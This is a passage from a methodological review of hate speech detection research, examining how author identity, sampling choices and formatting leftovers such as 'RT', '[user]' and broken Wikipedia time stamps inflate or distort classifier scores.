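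In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2020), Razo and Kübler questioned how much of this comes from the way researchers select posts. Wiegand and colleagues had compared collections that differed in both selection method and source, such as Wikipedia, Twitter and Facebook. Razo and Kübler compared selection methods within each source. They drew samples of 20,000 posts, either at random or by topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism", from Wikipedia comments and from comments on news sites that used the Civil Comments platform.

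Topic sampling again produced lower scores, but the effect was weaker. They put the difference at about 1%, compared with up to 18 points in the earlier study. That 1% seems too low, because their own results work out to a drop in macro F1 of about 6.6 points on the Wikipedia comments and 2.7 on the Civil Comments posts. Still, switching sources changed the score by about 16 points with random sampling, so they have good grounds for saying that the source matters more.

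They also weakened part of the case for suspecting the Waseem and Hovy scores. They found that the word list Wiegand and colleagues had used to identify open abuse matched 77% of the *non-abusive* Wikipedia comments in a random sample, so it is a poor measure of how openly abusive a dataset is. But they did not retest the Waseem and Hovy tweets or look at author bias, and the results on football and on the three accounts don't depend on the word list.

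### Scores after separating the users

Arango and colleagues started from two neural-network classifiers whose developers had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on these tweets. To show how little such scores might mean, they imagined a program that recognises only two people. It labels everything by the top racist account racist, everything by the top sexist account sexist, and everything else harmless. They calculated that it would reach an F1 of 87%. (Their published shares give about 84% if the three classes count equally, which hardly weakens the point.)

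The real classifiers had also benefited from simpler data leaks. One had learned its word representations from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. The other's developers had tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both the training and test sets. Once Arango and colleagues fixed these errors, macro F1 fell from 93.1% to 73.1% for the first classifier and from 94.5% to 79.6% for the second.

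When no author appeared in both the training and test sets, macro F1 dropped to 43.9% and 34.9%. The classifiers found only 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets, even though they now only had to separate hateful tweets from harmless ones, without telling racism from sexism.

These last figures probably exaggerate the effect. Because there were so few authors, the researchers built three splits by hand and kept the main racist account in the training data each time. In one split, the test set contained 1,335 hateful tweets, of which the top sexist account must have written about 1,320. That split was therefore mostly a test on one unseen person, and about half of the hateful tweets in training were anti-Islam tweets by someone else. Hateful tweets also made up 27% of the training data but 66% of the test data.

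In a cleaner comparison, Chaudhry and Lease ran a corrected version of one of these classifiers with tenfold cross-validation, splitting the tweets at random in one run and by user in another.

| Dataset | Macro F1, split by tweet | Macro F1, split by user |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 80.3% | 61.1% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 69.9% | 68.8% |

On the Waseem and Hovy data, F1 for sexism fell from 70.7% to 37.8%. Some of the drop comes from a shortage of training examples, because holding out either of the two big accounts removes a third or more of the sexist tweets. Scores on the other dataset, a collection of offensive tweets compiled by Davidson and colleagues, barely changed, although its users averaged 24 tweets each, compared with seven in the Waseem and Hovy data. The difference is that the hateful tweets in the Davidson data came from many authors, with 566 users writing about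 1,100 of them, or two each. Having many posts per author does little harm as long as no single author supplies much of a class.

Arango and colleagues also tried capping each user at 250 tweets per class. That left only 1,490 hateful tweets, so they added 1,430 from the Davidson data. With users still kept apart, macro F1 recovered to 78.4% and 75.8%. The cap may not explain all of the recovery. The added Davidson tweets were all hateful, so anything that distinguishes the two collections now helps to predict the label.

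The results on a third dataset, from the SemEval 2019 competition, are also less encouraging than they look. After the change in training data, F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21% for both classifiers to 52.8% for one and 62.3% for the other. But 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet as hateful would score 59%. Macro F1, on which such a program would score poorly, rose by only four and seven points.

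Nobody outside SemEval could check that dataset for author bias. When Arango and colleagues asked which tweets shared an author, the organisers declined to say, citing privacy law and arguing that hate speech detection should focus on language, not users. Datasets can avoid this bias. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a collection of tweets from 9,534 users, only seven of whom wrote more than two of them.

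### Probing a classifier for authorship

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a larger model's internal representations to see what information they hold. Researchers can use one to look for author information inside a classifier instead of inferring it from the scores. In *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026), Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues used a probe to look for authorship in hate speech detection (HSD).

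The researchers started with BERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of general text, and trained it further to separate hateful posts from harmless ones. BERT represents each post as 768 numbers, which its last layer uses to compute a hate score. Using these numbers from posts with known authors, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict the author, then tested it on other posts by the same people. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the original BERT, which had not been trained on hate speech labels.

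The Twitter data again came from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, of which 9,523 tweets could still be downloaded, and was limited to the ten most active authors. The Reddit data came from the 25 or 50 most active authors in another hate speech dataset.

| Data | Always guessing the commonest author | Probe before hate speech training | Probe after | Eta squared | Mean false positive rate | Standard deviation between authors |
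|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 10 authors | 53.1% | 83.96% | 88.24% | 0.61 | 16.4% | 20.8 points |
| Reddit, 25 authors | 8.2% | 40.69% | 39.83% | 0.22 | 7.7% | 10.8 points |
| Reddit, 50 authors | 4.5% | 25.35% | 21.73% | 0.22 | 8.3% | 15.6 points |

The text of a post evidently contains a lot of information about its author. The Reddit result is more impressive, because the Twitter task is mostly a matter of telling three accounts apart. Those three wrote 97% of the tweets, and the other seven wrote fewer than 200 between them. Names and similar details in the text seem to explain only a little of the Twitter figure. When the researchers removed the personal details that an anonymisation tool could find and retrained the classifier, the probe was still right 82.6% of the time.

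Hate speech training itself did little to help the probe identify authors. On Twitter, the gain was 4.3 percentage points, or about 58 more correct answers out of roughly 1,360. On Reddit, the probe did slightly worse after the training, with correct answers falling from 94 to 92 out of 231 in the smaller set and from 91 to 78 out of 359 in the larger one.

BERT could have made the gain on Twitter without learning anyone's style. If one account posts mostly hate and another mostly harmless tweets, a representation that separates hate more sharply will also separate the two accounts.

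### Does the classifier use what the probe finds?

A probe shows that information is present, but the classifier may not use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) restates this distinction in its review of earlier work. BERT's last layer reduces 768 numbers to a single hate score, and the features that identify an author may have no effect on that score.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) that a model can encode information it doesn't need for its task. They trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help. A probe recovered the tense of new sentences from the model's representations 82.79% of the time, compared with 82.93% for a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word representations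 the model started with. For a similar model, starting with random ones instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.48% to 61.4%.

BERT seems to encode authorship whether or not the task needs it, since a probe could already identify a tweet's author 83.96% of the time before any hate speech training. To test whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues propose in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removing it from the representation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. In their experiments on BERT, how well a probe could recover a property did not correlate with how important it was for the task.

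A weak probe result doesn't prove that a model ignores the information either, so the lower probe scores on Reddit after training don't show that the classifier had stopped using authorship. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the parts representing the objects, although changing those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing the corresponding parts did affect the answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count.

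The comparison by Chaudhry and Lease is better evidence that a classifier uses author cues, because it measures how predictions change when the classifier has never seen the author before. But it tested an older type of network, and Meisenbacher and colleagues did not repeat it for BERT.

### Eta squared and false positives by author

Meisenbacher and colleagues also measured eta squared, the share of the variance in the classifier's hate scores that lies between authors. It is 0 if every author has the same average score, and 1 if the scores differ between authors but never within one author's posts. On Twitter it was 0.61, which they take as a sign that authorship has become entangled with hate speech detection.

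However, eta squared also rises when some authors actually post more hate than others. Suppose two people write 100 posts each, and 90 of one person's posts are hateful and 10 of the other's. A perfect classifier gives every hateful post a score of 1 and every harmless post a score of 0, so the authors' averages are 0.9 and 0.1 and the overall average is 0.5. The variance between authors is 0.4² = 0.16 and the total variance is 0.25, so eta squared is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. That is higher than the Twitter result, even though this classifier makes no mistakes and uses no information about authors. If both people posted hate half the time, eta squared for the same classifier would be 0.

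The paper does not report the eta squared of the true labels, which would be a useful baseline. The Reddit values also need a correction for small samples. Randomly shuffling the authors' names would still give an average eta squared of 24/230, or 0.10, with 25 authors and 231 test comments, and 0.14 with 50 authors and 359 comments. Roughly half of the reported 0.22 could therefore be due to chance.

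False positive rates are calculated only from harmless posts, so if a classifier flags one person's harmless posts much more often than another's, the difference can't come from how much hate each of them writes. It could still come from their topics, since someone who often discusses Islam without hostility may get more false alarms than someone who discusses cooking. Meisenbacher and colleagues calculated the rate for each author and reported the standard deviation across authors, which they argue should be close to zero in a fair system.

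With so little data, the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged can be expected to vary considerably between authors by chance alone. In the smaller Reddit test set, each author has only about six harmless comments, so a single mistake moves that author's rate by about 16 points. If all 25 authors had the same underlying rate of 7.7%, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, and the researchers found 10.8. The spread on Twitter is wider, but seven of the ten authors there have only about six test tweets each, including hateful ones. Showing whether the classifier wrongly flags some authors more often than others would require far more harmless posts per author.

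## When does the author's identity count as evidence?

Ruster tried to keep author cues out of his classifier, but some researchers add author information on purpose, because people who have posted hate speech before are more likely to do it again and because some posts are hard to interpret without knowing who wrote them.

Suppose a post's wording is three times as common in hateful posts as in harmless ones. The chance that the post is hateful is 75% if half of its author's posts are hateful, but only about 3% if one in a hundred is. A classifier that uses the author's record should therefore make fewer mistakes overall, but it will also treat the same words differently depending on who posted them.

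There is some evidence that an account's record does predict its future. Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, had people judge whole accounts instead of single tweets. The annotators called 544 accounts hateful and 4,427 normal. About three months after the data collection, Twitter had suspended 17.6% of the hateful accounts and 0.9% of the normal ones. (Twitter also suspends accounts for other reasons, especially spam, so this is only a rough measure of further hate speech.)

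Ribeiro and colleagues also give the example of an ambiguous tweet saying that something "should have happened long ago". On its own, it could be about almost anything, but it was a reply to a tweet that mentioned the Holocaust, and the author's profile contained white-supremacist imagery.

### Profiles built from followers

In *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019) described authors by their connections. They built a network of 1,836 authors from the Waseem and Hovy data, linking two authors if either followed the other. They used node2vec to give each author a profile of 200 numbers, chosen to predict which other authors were nearby. Authors in the same circle get similar profiles even if they write about different things. The researchers added these profiles to a logistic regression that already used the character sequences in each tweet.

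Adding the author's profile to the tweet's text raised F1, weighted by class size, from 83.8% to 87.6%. On sexist tweets, F1 rose from 72.1% to 82.5%. A classifier that used only the profile reached 70.9% on sexist tweets, almost as good as the text alone, but 0.6% on racist tweets.

The profile-only classifier found 75% of the sexist tweets, about what it would have found by recognising the two accounts that wrote more than 70% of them. Both accounts were almost certainly in both the training and test data, because the ten folds were balanced by class, not separated by author. Mishra and colleagues instead explain the result for sexism by the close connections among many of the 527 users who wrote sexist tweets.

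The failure on racism may have a simple technical cause. About 400 authors had no links to anyone else in the network, and the researchers gave all of them the same profile, a row of zeros. If the account behind nearly all the racist tweets was one of these, the classifier couldn't distinguish it from the other isolated authors. Mishra and colleagues mention isolation as one possible reason.

They did not test their method on unseen authors. It could work in principle, since a new author who follows known offenders would get a profile similar to theirs, but these scores don't show whether it does.

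Some of the tweets that the profiles helped to classify contain no visible hate. One calls somebody's response "pretty terrifying". The annotators labelled it sexist after considering the surrounding discussion, which the classifier doesn't see, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that the profile stands in for that discussion. If so, it would be better to give the classifier the discussion itself, because it is more relevant to the tweet than information about the author's friends.

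### Profiles built from other tweets

Chaudhry and Lease downloaded each author's 20 latest tweets, averaged the numerical representations of their words, and gave the classifier this average along with the tweet being classified. Unlike Mishra and colleagues, they tested the method both ways. The table shows macro F1.

| Dataset | Split by tweet, text only | Split by tweet, with profile | Split by user, text only | Split by user, with profile |
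|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 80.3% | 87.6% | 61.1% | 63.6% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 69.9% | 70.0% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| Arango and colleagues' mixture of the two | 82.0% | 84.6% | 75.7% | 76.1% |

When the authors are new, the gain shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.5 on the Waseem and Hovy data and almost disappears on the other two datasets.

This is probably because the profile uses a person's 20 latest tweets, so it is the same for every tweet by that person that the program classifies. When the training data includes other tweets by that person, the profile works much like a username.

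Chaudhry and Lease attribute part of the poor result on the Davidson data to missing tweet history, since about 28% of the tweets came from users with five or fewer tweets available to download. But for users with at least 16 tweets, macro F1 only rose from 70.1% to 70.3%, so missing history can't be the main problem.

A split by user is arguably too strict for a platform, which may already have labelled posts from many of the people it moderates. A more realistic test would train on people's earlier posts and test on their later ones. These profiles can't be used for that because Chaudhry and Lease downloaded each author's latest tweets, not the ones immediately before the tweet being classified, so some may have been written after it. They acknowledge that in practice a profile should use only earlier tweets.

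### The same tweet from three authors

Overall scores don't show how author information affects the classification of a particular post. Mosca, Wich and Groh (2021), in *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection*, examined this more directly with two small neural networks trained on the Waseem and Hovy data. The text model received only the words in a tweet, while the social model also received every word the tweet's author had used in the dataset and the author's connections to other users.

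Over five random splits, average F1 rose from 82.9% for the text model to 87.2% for the social model. Most of the improvement was on sexist tweets. The researchers did not separate authors between the training and test sets, and an author's vocabulary included words from the test tweets, so the improvement isn't evidence about performance on new authors.

Mosca and colleagues then wrote two tweets of their own. One said that Muslims are the worst, "together with their god", and the other said that Black people are the worst, "together with their slang". The text model gave the first a 75% probability of being racist and the second only 24%, presumably because most of the racist tweets in the data attack Islam. The social model gave the second tweet 55%, enough to classify it correctly. They conclude that author information might reduce the bias that comes from the text.

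Next they kept the anti-Muslim tweet the same and changed only its author, picking one user at random from each of three groups. The social model gave a 64% probability of racism when the user had posted other racist tweets, 12% when the user had posted sexist tweets, and 19% when the user had posted nothing hateful. They then estimated Shapley values, which measure a feature's contribution by averaging how much it changes the prediction when added to different combinations of the other features. The words contributed about the same amount each time, and the difference came from the author.

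The reduced bias and the new bias may be one effect. If the words count for less, then both which group a tweet attacks and whether it attacks anyone matter less. An openly anti-Muslim tweet from someone with a clean record scored 75% in the text model and 19% in the social model. The researchers don't specify which author they attached to the anti-Black tweet when it scored 55%. With a different author, it might have scored much lower.

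The experiment is small, with two invented tweets and one user of each kind. It also uses the skewed Waseem and Hovy data, where the author is an unusually good clue to whether a tweet is hateful. Because both invented tweets were hateful, the experiment shows how a model can miss hate from users with no record of it, but it doesn't test whether the model wrongly flags harmless tweets from users who have posted hate before. Attaching a harmless tweet to the same three users would have tested that.

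### When the author is what investigators are looking for

People who investigate sock puppets on Wikipedia look for a hidden link between accounts, so a pet phrase or an odd way of describing edits is legitimate evidence.

Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, trained a separate classifier for each investigation. Each classifier learned from the page titles and edit summaries of the account with the most edits, and was then tested on distinguishing the linked accounts' edits from other people's. This is nearly the opposite of an author-disjoint split, since the same person is deliberately in both the training and test data.

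They left out usernames and took the other people's edits from the same articles and period. The classifier therefore couldn't do well just by recognising a date or a popular topic, as Ruster's classifier may have done on the oldest deletion discussions.

Some accounts had as few as ten edits to learn from. Raszewski and De Kock therefore used meta-learning, in which they trained the model on 12,194 earlier investigations to find a starting point from which it could adapt quickly to a new person. On 1,355 other investigations, this raised the average AUC from 0.68 to 0.79 and precision from 60% to 69%, so about three in ten of the edits the model attributed to sock puppets still came from somebody else. Raszewski and De Kock say the method can't replace human investigators. They also say it might mistakenly expose people who have good reasons for a second account, such as their safety when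 editing articles on contentious political subjects.

Mielinytė and Ross (2023) report an apparently better result in *Detecting Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, but for a different task. They trained RoBERTa, a neural network similar to BERT, on talk-page contributions from 4,966 accounts, half of which Wikipedia had blocked for sock puppetry. The classifier labels each account as a sock puppet or legitimate, without linking it to any other account. It caught 84.4% of the sock puppets and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the legitimate accounts.

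For this task, the classifier has to find something that sock puppets in general have in common. One person's habits are no longer the evidence investigators need, and spurious cues become a problem again.

Mielinytė did remove most signatures. In her 2023 thesis, also titled *Detecting Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, she replaced the standard form and some common alternatives with a neutral placeholder so that usernames wouldn't influence the result. More unusual signatures may have survived, as they did in Ruster's data. She used a different placeholder for the signatures that a bot adds to unsigned comments, so the classifier still had information about who forgets to sign. Newcomers probably forget more often, whether or not they are sock puppets.

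The amount of text is another possible cue. The legitimate accounts had made an average of 43 contributions each, and the sock puppets 16. Mielinytė argues that RoBERTa couldn't use this difference because the software pads shorter texts to the same length. But the model can distinguish padding from text, so it could still detect a short history.

She also split the data by account without recording which accounts had the same owner, so two sock puppets belonging to one person could end up on opposite sides of the split. The 84.4% may therefore partly reflect people whose posts were also in the training data.

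In further tests, the false positive rate was 13.4% on new topics and 12.8% on later dates. Mielinytė and Ross acknowledge that even 9.8% would be far too high for automatic blocking. At that rate, if one in 100 accounts were a sock puppet, a scan of 10,000 accounts would catch 84 of the 100 sock puppets and flag 970 innocent accounts. They suggest using the classifier to pick out accounts for human review, or as extra evidence about accounts that users have already reported.

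### Language models that can see a profile

Platforms have begun to use large language models as moderators, giving them a written policy instead of training them on labelled posts. These models can also take in the name and picture next to a post. Thomas Davidson (2026), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, tested whether such details affect their decisions. (He also led the team that compiled the Davidson tweets.)

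Davidson used conjoint experiments, which vary several attributes of a case at once to estimate the effect of each. The models received a hate speech policy and simulated posts that differed in their use of slurs, the author's demographics and other attributes. For comparison, 1,854 people also took part. His replication files contain experiments with GPT-4o, Gemini and open-weight models, as well as sets of posts labelled "nameless" and "faceless", presumably to measure how much the name and the picture each contribute.

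Davidson found that the larger models used context and that their decisions agreed closely with people's, but he also found pervasive demographic biases. In an earlier version of the study, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, GPT-4o used the author's race when deciding whether racist language or a reclaimed slur broke the policy.

Agreement with human judgments doesn't make a classifier's use of the author's identity fair, since people may have the same biases. But ignoring the author would also be a mistake for reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted as a sign of pride or friendship. Their meaning can depend on whether the speaker belongs to the group.

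Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, and found that none agreed reliably with annotators from the communities concerned. However, the annotators had been told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the models had only the text. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from this missing information and not from poor judgement. (*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) and *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) study a separate question, the effect of giving the model itself a persona.)

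### Judging an account and judging a sentence

Whether an author cue is spurious depends on what the label is supposed to mean. A favourite phrase is good evidence that an account belongs to somebody Wikipedia has already blocked, but it isn't evidence that a sentence is hateful, even if it raises the classifier's score. Reclaimed slurs are a partial exception, because the speaker's relation to the group matters, though how often the speaker has broken the rules does not.

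Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by asking annotators whether an *account* endorsed hateful content. In their data, hateful users were 71 times more likely to retweet other hateful users. A classifier that used the retweet network reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for classifiers based on content. Retweets are reasonable evidence about what an account endorses, but it would be harder to justify using them to decide whether the account's next tweet is hateful.

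The main fairness objection is that people can change. Chaudhry and Lease ask whether a "reformed hater" could ever overcome an old profile. Suppose half of someone's posts used to be hateful, but they have since stopped writing such posts. A classifier that relies on the old record will still give the ambiguous post from the earlier example a 75% chance of being hateful, although the true chance is now close to zero. If the platform adds each false alarm to the record, those errors will lead to more false alarms. Chaudhry and Lease suggest giving older tweets less weight or using only recent ones.

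It's hard to predict which users will change their behavior. In *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025) used 753 features to study how 16,828 Reddit users behaved after the site banned many communities in 2020. Even with that many features, they set out to estimate shifts across the whole group, not to predict precisely what each person would do.

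The counterargument from moderation is that platforms already suspend people for repeated abuse and have far too many posts to check by hand. Chaudhry and Lease write that platforms "cannot afford to ignore such a strong predictive signal". This is a good argument for using someone's record to decide whose posts a moderator should read first, or how severe a penalty should be. It is a weaker argument for using the record to decide whether a particular sentence is hateful, especially since Chaudhry and Lease's profiles helped so little with new authors.

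They also think platforms have a significant problem with the opposite of the reformed hater, the suspended user who opens a new account and behaves the same way. A profile of past tweets won't help much, because the new account doesn't have any. The platform would first have to link it to the old one, as Raszewski and De Kock tried to do.

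## Which formatting tokens have been mistaken for hate speech?

Collecting posts from many authors stops one person from dominating a class, but it doesn't remove formatting tokens, which can appear in anyone's posts. The best-documented examples are "RT", which marks a retweet, and "[user]", which researchers substitute for usernames. In one large set of tweets, both were among the ten tokens most strongly associated with hate speech. It is much less clear how far classifiers rely on them.

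### Retweets and usernames on four platforms

Ramponi and Tonelli looked for cues in four datasets, including the tweets. They chose datasets whose creators had not searched for keywords or particular users, to limit the kinds of bias found in the Waseem and Hovy data.

| Platform | Sampling | Hateful | Not hateful | Share hateful | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | By community | 1,688 | 19,888 | 7.8% | 485 |
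| Twitter | Random, boosted to include more hateful tweets | 3,937 | 70,554 | 5.3% | 10,911 |
| Gab | Random | 1,785 | 24,829 | 6.7% | 521 |
| Stormfront | Random | 1,192 | 9,256 | 11.4% | 255 |

"Hateful" here means attacking a protected group, or a person for belonging to one. The Twitter posts in the "not hateful" column therefore include some that annotators considered abusive but not hateful.

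Ramponi and Tonelli replaced usernames, web addresses and email addresses with the same placeholders on all four platforms. They then ranked tokens by their association with the hateful class, using a reweighted version of PMI. On Twitter, "rt" ranked third and "[user]" fifth, both ahead of "idiot". Neither was in the top ten on the other platforms. This is expected for "rt", which marks retweets, but Gab users also address each other by username, so the presence of usernames is not enough to associate "[user]" with the hateful class.

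These rankings show an association in the data. As evidence of an effect on a classifier, Ramponi and Tonelli report that BERT, trained on hate speech data, wrongly labelled "RT [user]: I'm mad at this" as hateful. They attribute the error to spurious tokens.

The example is plausible but doesn't isolate the cause. "Mad" is on their list of tokens with a spurious link to hate speech, so it may have contributed as much as the retweet marker did. They don't report how BERT classified the sentence without "RT [user]:". Their later masking experiments don't help, because they masked neither "rt" nor "[user]".

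### What a username placeholder leaves behind

Replacing usernames with a placeholder protects people's privacy and stops a classifier from associating particular names with hate. The placeholders still show that a post addresses somebody and how many people it names. For example, "@ann @ben @cal you never learn" becomes "[user] [user] [user] you never learn". A model that takes word order into account can also use the placeholder's position, since a username at the start of a tweet often means that the tweet is a reply.

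*The Virality of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Maarouf, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel, 2022) points out that hate speech that mentions a user appears to be directed at a specific target, whereas other hate speech attacks a group in general. It is reasonable for a classifier of personal attacks to consider whether a post addresses anyone. This is weaker evidence of hate speech as Ramponi and Tonelli define it, since a post can attack a religion without naming a user, and most replies presumably attack nobody.

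Some researchers make the placeholders easier for a model to learn from. *Unified and Multilingual Author Profiling for Detecting Haters* (2021) describes a system for a competition to identify Twitter users who spread hate speech. The organisers had replaced usernames, links and hashtags with tags. The developers added these tags, and one for "RT", to their models' vocabularies, so each became a single token.

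The competition data contained 200 English-language profiles of 200 tweets each, and half of the profiles belonged to hate speech spreaders. Since the labels apply to accounts and not to single tweets, retweeting habits may be legitimate evidence here, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' study of hateful accounts.

### Where the retweet markers came from

The text of a retweet normally begins with "RT", the original author's username and a colon. When researchers replace usernames with "[user]", every such retweet contains that token at least once. The tokens in third and fifth place on the Twitter list may therefore partly reflect the same cue. Recalculating the scores without retweets would show whether "[user]" has an association of its own.

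The way tweets spread may explain why "RT" was associated with hate. Maarouf and colleagues used the same collection of labelled tweets and looked up whether each was an original, a reply or a retweet. They replaced retweets with the originals, dropped the replies, and then collected every retweet of the 25,219 originals. The 991 hateful tweets had an average of 21.5 retweets each, and the 24,228 normal ones had 1.8. (These averages come from the paper's totals. It reports 22.10 and 2.73, probably because it counted the original tweets as well.)

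In a random sample of these originals and retweets, about 96% of the hateful posts would be retweets, compared with 65% of the normal ones. "RT" would then predict hate only because the hateful tweets had been retweeted more.

However, Ramponi and Tonelli removed duplicates. Retweets of the same post have the same text, so a hateful tweet that appeared in the sample as a hundred retweets would count only once. The association could remain after this step if a larger share of distinct hateful tweets than of other tweets had entered the sample as retweets. The averages don't show whether this happened, because a few viral tweets can raise them a lot, and more than half of the 25,219 originals had no retweets. Neither study tests whether differences in spread explain the rank of "rt".

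Decisions about which posts to keep can also turn links into cues. Ramponi and Tonelli left out tweets that annotators had labelled as spam. If they had put these tweets in the non-hateful class, "[url]" might have become a sign of a harmless post, since spam often contains links. A classifier could then miss a hateful tweet because it contained a link. The published rankings would not reveal such a cue, because they cover only tokens associated with the hateful class.

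Formatting tokens don't stand out in every dataset. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) looked for terms that BERT had overfitted in three datasets, which contained misogynistic posts in English, misogynistic posts in Italian, and hateful tweets. They measured how much of the surrounding text BERT used to represent each term, and treated low use as a sign of overfitting. The ten highest-ranked terms in each dataset were slurs, insults and ordinary words such as "girls", "trying" and "okay".

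This is some evidence against a general problem with formatting, but the method could easily miss "RT". Attanasio and colleagues found that the method tends to pick out terms that occur almost entirely in hateful posts, such as "shut", which had a 96% association with the hateful class. A retweet marker is common in both classes, so it can shift many predictions slightly without being strongly associated with the hateful class.

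### Broken time stamps in Wikipedia comments

The Wikipedia corpus published by Wulczyn and colleagues also reflects how they collected it. Because personal attacks are rare, they supplemented 37,611 random comments with 78,126 that users posted around the time they were blocked for such attacks. As a result, about 97.5% of the attacks in the corpus come from the blocked users, as do 64% of the other comments.

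Anything that reveals which sample a comment came from therefore helps to predict the label. Suppose a neutral phrase appears only in comments by blocked users, and is equally common in their attacks and their other comments. Its presence would still multiply the odds that a comment is an attack by about 1.5. A phrase found only in the random sample would divide the odds by almost 15. Leftover text from unblock requests is a likely example of a phrase that raises the odds, because people write these requests soon after they are blocked.

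Wulczyn and colleagues reconstructed the comments by comparing every version of a discussion page with the one before and treating the added text as a comment. This preserved attacks that other users had since deleted. They then removed HTML and Wikipedia's own markup, and used patterns to filter out messages from bots and common administrative templates. The filtering reduced the full collection from 95.1 million comments to 63.4 million, from which they drew the two samples.

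Complete signatures are rare in the published comments, but pieces of them remain. Some comments begin with part of a date and end with a time. One begins with ", 8 January 2016 (UTC)" and ends with "23:12".

The method of comparing versions probably explains this odd order. Suppose a discussion ends with a comment signed "20:49, 8 January 2016 (UTC)", and somebody adds "Thanks. 23:12, 8 January 2016 (UTC)". The date now appears twice. If the software matches the old date to the second copy, the added text becomes ", 8 January 2016 (UTC) Thanks. 23:12". A pattern for complete time stamps won't match this text.

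Another comment fits this explanation well. It begins with "January 2016 (UTC)" and ends with "03:47, 11", as one would expect if the previous comment was from the same month but a different day. The length of the fragment therefore roughly indicates how much time passed between the two comments. Although a date fragment is not a personal attack, its length could be weakly related to attacks, since Wulczyn and colleagues found that attacks cluster together in discussions.

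Other leftovers could identify individual authors. At least one comment still ends with its author's IP address, which Wikipedia displays in place of a username when someone edits without logging in. A maple leaf symbol, apparently from one editor's signature, appears in at least four comments, three about the term "gender-neutral" and one about a band. All four are in the sample of blocked users, and annotators judged none to be attacks. Three are in the training data and one is in the test data, so a classifier could in principle recognise this editor, although four comments out of 115,737 would barely affect its overall score.

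Jigsaw, the Google unit where two of the three researchers worked, released toxic comment data through the competition site Kaggle, and that data has similar leftovers. A script for cleaning it contains patterns for usernames, IP addresses, time stamps, the "talk" link in signatures and the phrase "2nd Unblock Request". The script includes the short forms of eleven months but omits "Oct", so it would leave the month in a date written as "3 Oct 2007". A gap like this is enough to produce a fragment such as Ruster's "oct", though that one may have survived for a different reason.

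These examples show only that the fragments are present. To test whether they are associated with attacks, one would have to count how often they occur in attacks and in other comments, which is possible because the labels are public. Wulczyn and colleagues' best classifier used sequences of up to five characters, so it could have learned parts of a time stamp. But the one feature they single out as important is "thank", an ordinary word with an obvious connection to civility.

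### Bot notices and character codes

Datasets can contain large numbers of automatic messages. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) reports that a collection of comments removed from Reddit included 101,502 warnings from AutoModerator, a bot that enforces rules set by moderators. The bot had sent these warnings to users after a removal. The researchers discarded them because they had not broken any rules.

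They also discarded 1,051,623 replies to removed comments, because Reddit moderators had told them that removing a comment sometimes removes all its replies too. In both cases, the "removed" label would have reflected what happened to a comment, not its content. If the notices had stayed in, a classifier could have learned to treat their standard wording as a sign of rule-breaking. The notices were in the removed class, but the source doesn't compare how often they appeared there and in other comments, or test their effect on a classifier.

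Labeling comments by the community in which they appeared, as *A Web of Hate* (2017) does, creates a different risk. Moderators can write different automatic messages for each community, so a classifier could learn to predict the label from a repeated notice that no member wrote. The researchers removed AutoModerator's comments before training, as a precaution against a problem they had not demonstrated.

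Fragments of computer code can also look like words. *Will I Get Hate Speech* (2025), which describes a system for predicting how many abusive replies a tweet will receive, reports finding "amp", "ud" and "ua" in its training data. "Amp" is left when a program strips the punctuation from "&amp;amp;", the HTML code for an ampersand. The other two look like pieces of the codes for emoji and other special characters. The developers added all three to the list of words to delete, along with "user". They noticed these tokens while making word clouds, which display common words in larger type, so the tokens were probably frequent, but that doesn't show that they were associated with abuse.

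## How does feature inspection reveal these cues?

In feature inspection, a researcher looks at the terms that most influence a classifier, or that are most strongly associated with a label, and judges whether that influence or association makes sense. Word clouds like those that revealed "amp" and "ud" show only how often terms appear.

### Reading the largest weights

With a linear classifier, feature inspection means sorting the terms by weight and reading both ends of the list. The next step is to read some of the posts containing each suspicious term. Ruster saw "oct" and "utc" in such a list, but he had to read posts to conclude that they came from customised signatures.

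Spurious words are common among those a classifier weights most heavily. Wang and Culotta hand-labelled some of the words with the largest weights in several classifiers. Of the labelled words that pointed towards toxicity, 72 out of 117 were spurious in a set of tweets and 40 out of 113 in a set of online comments.

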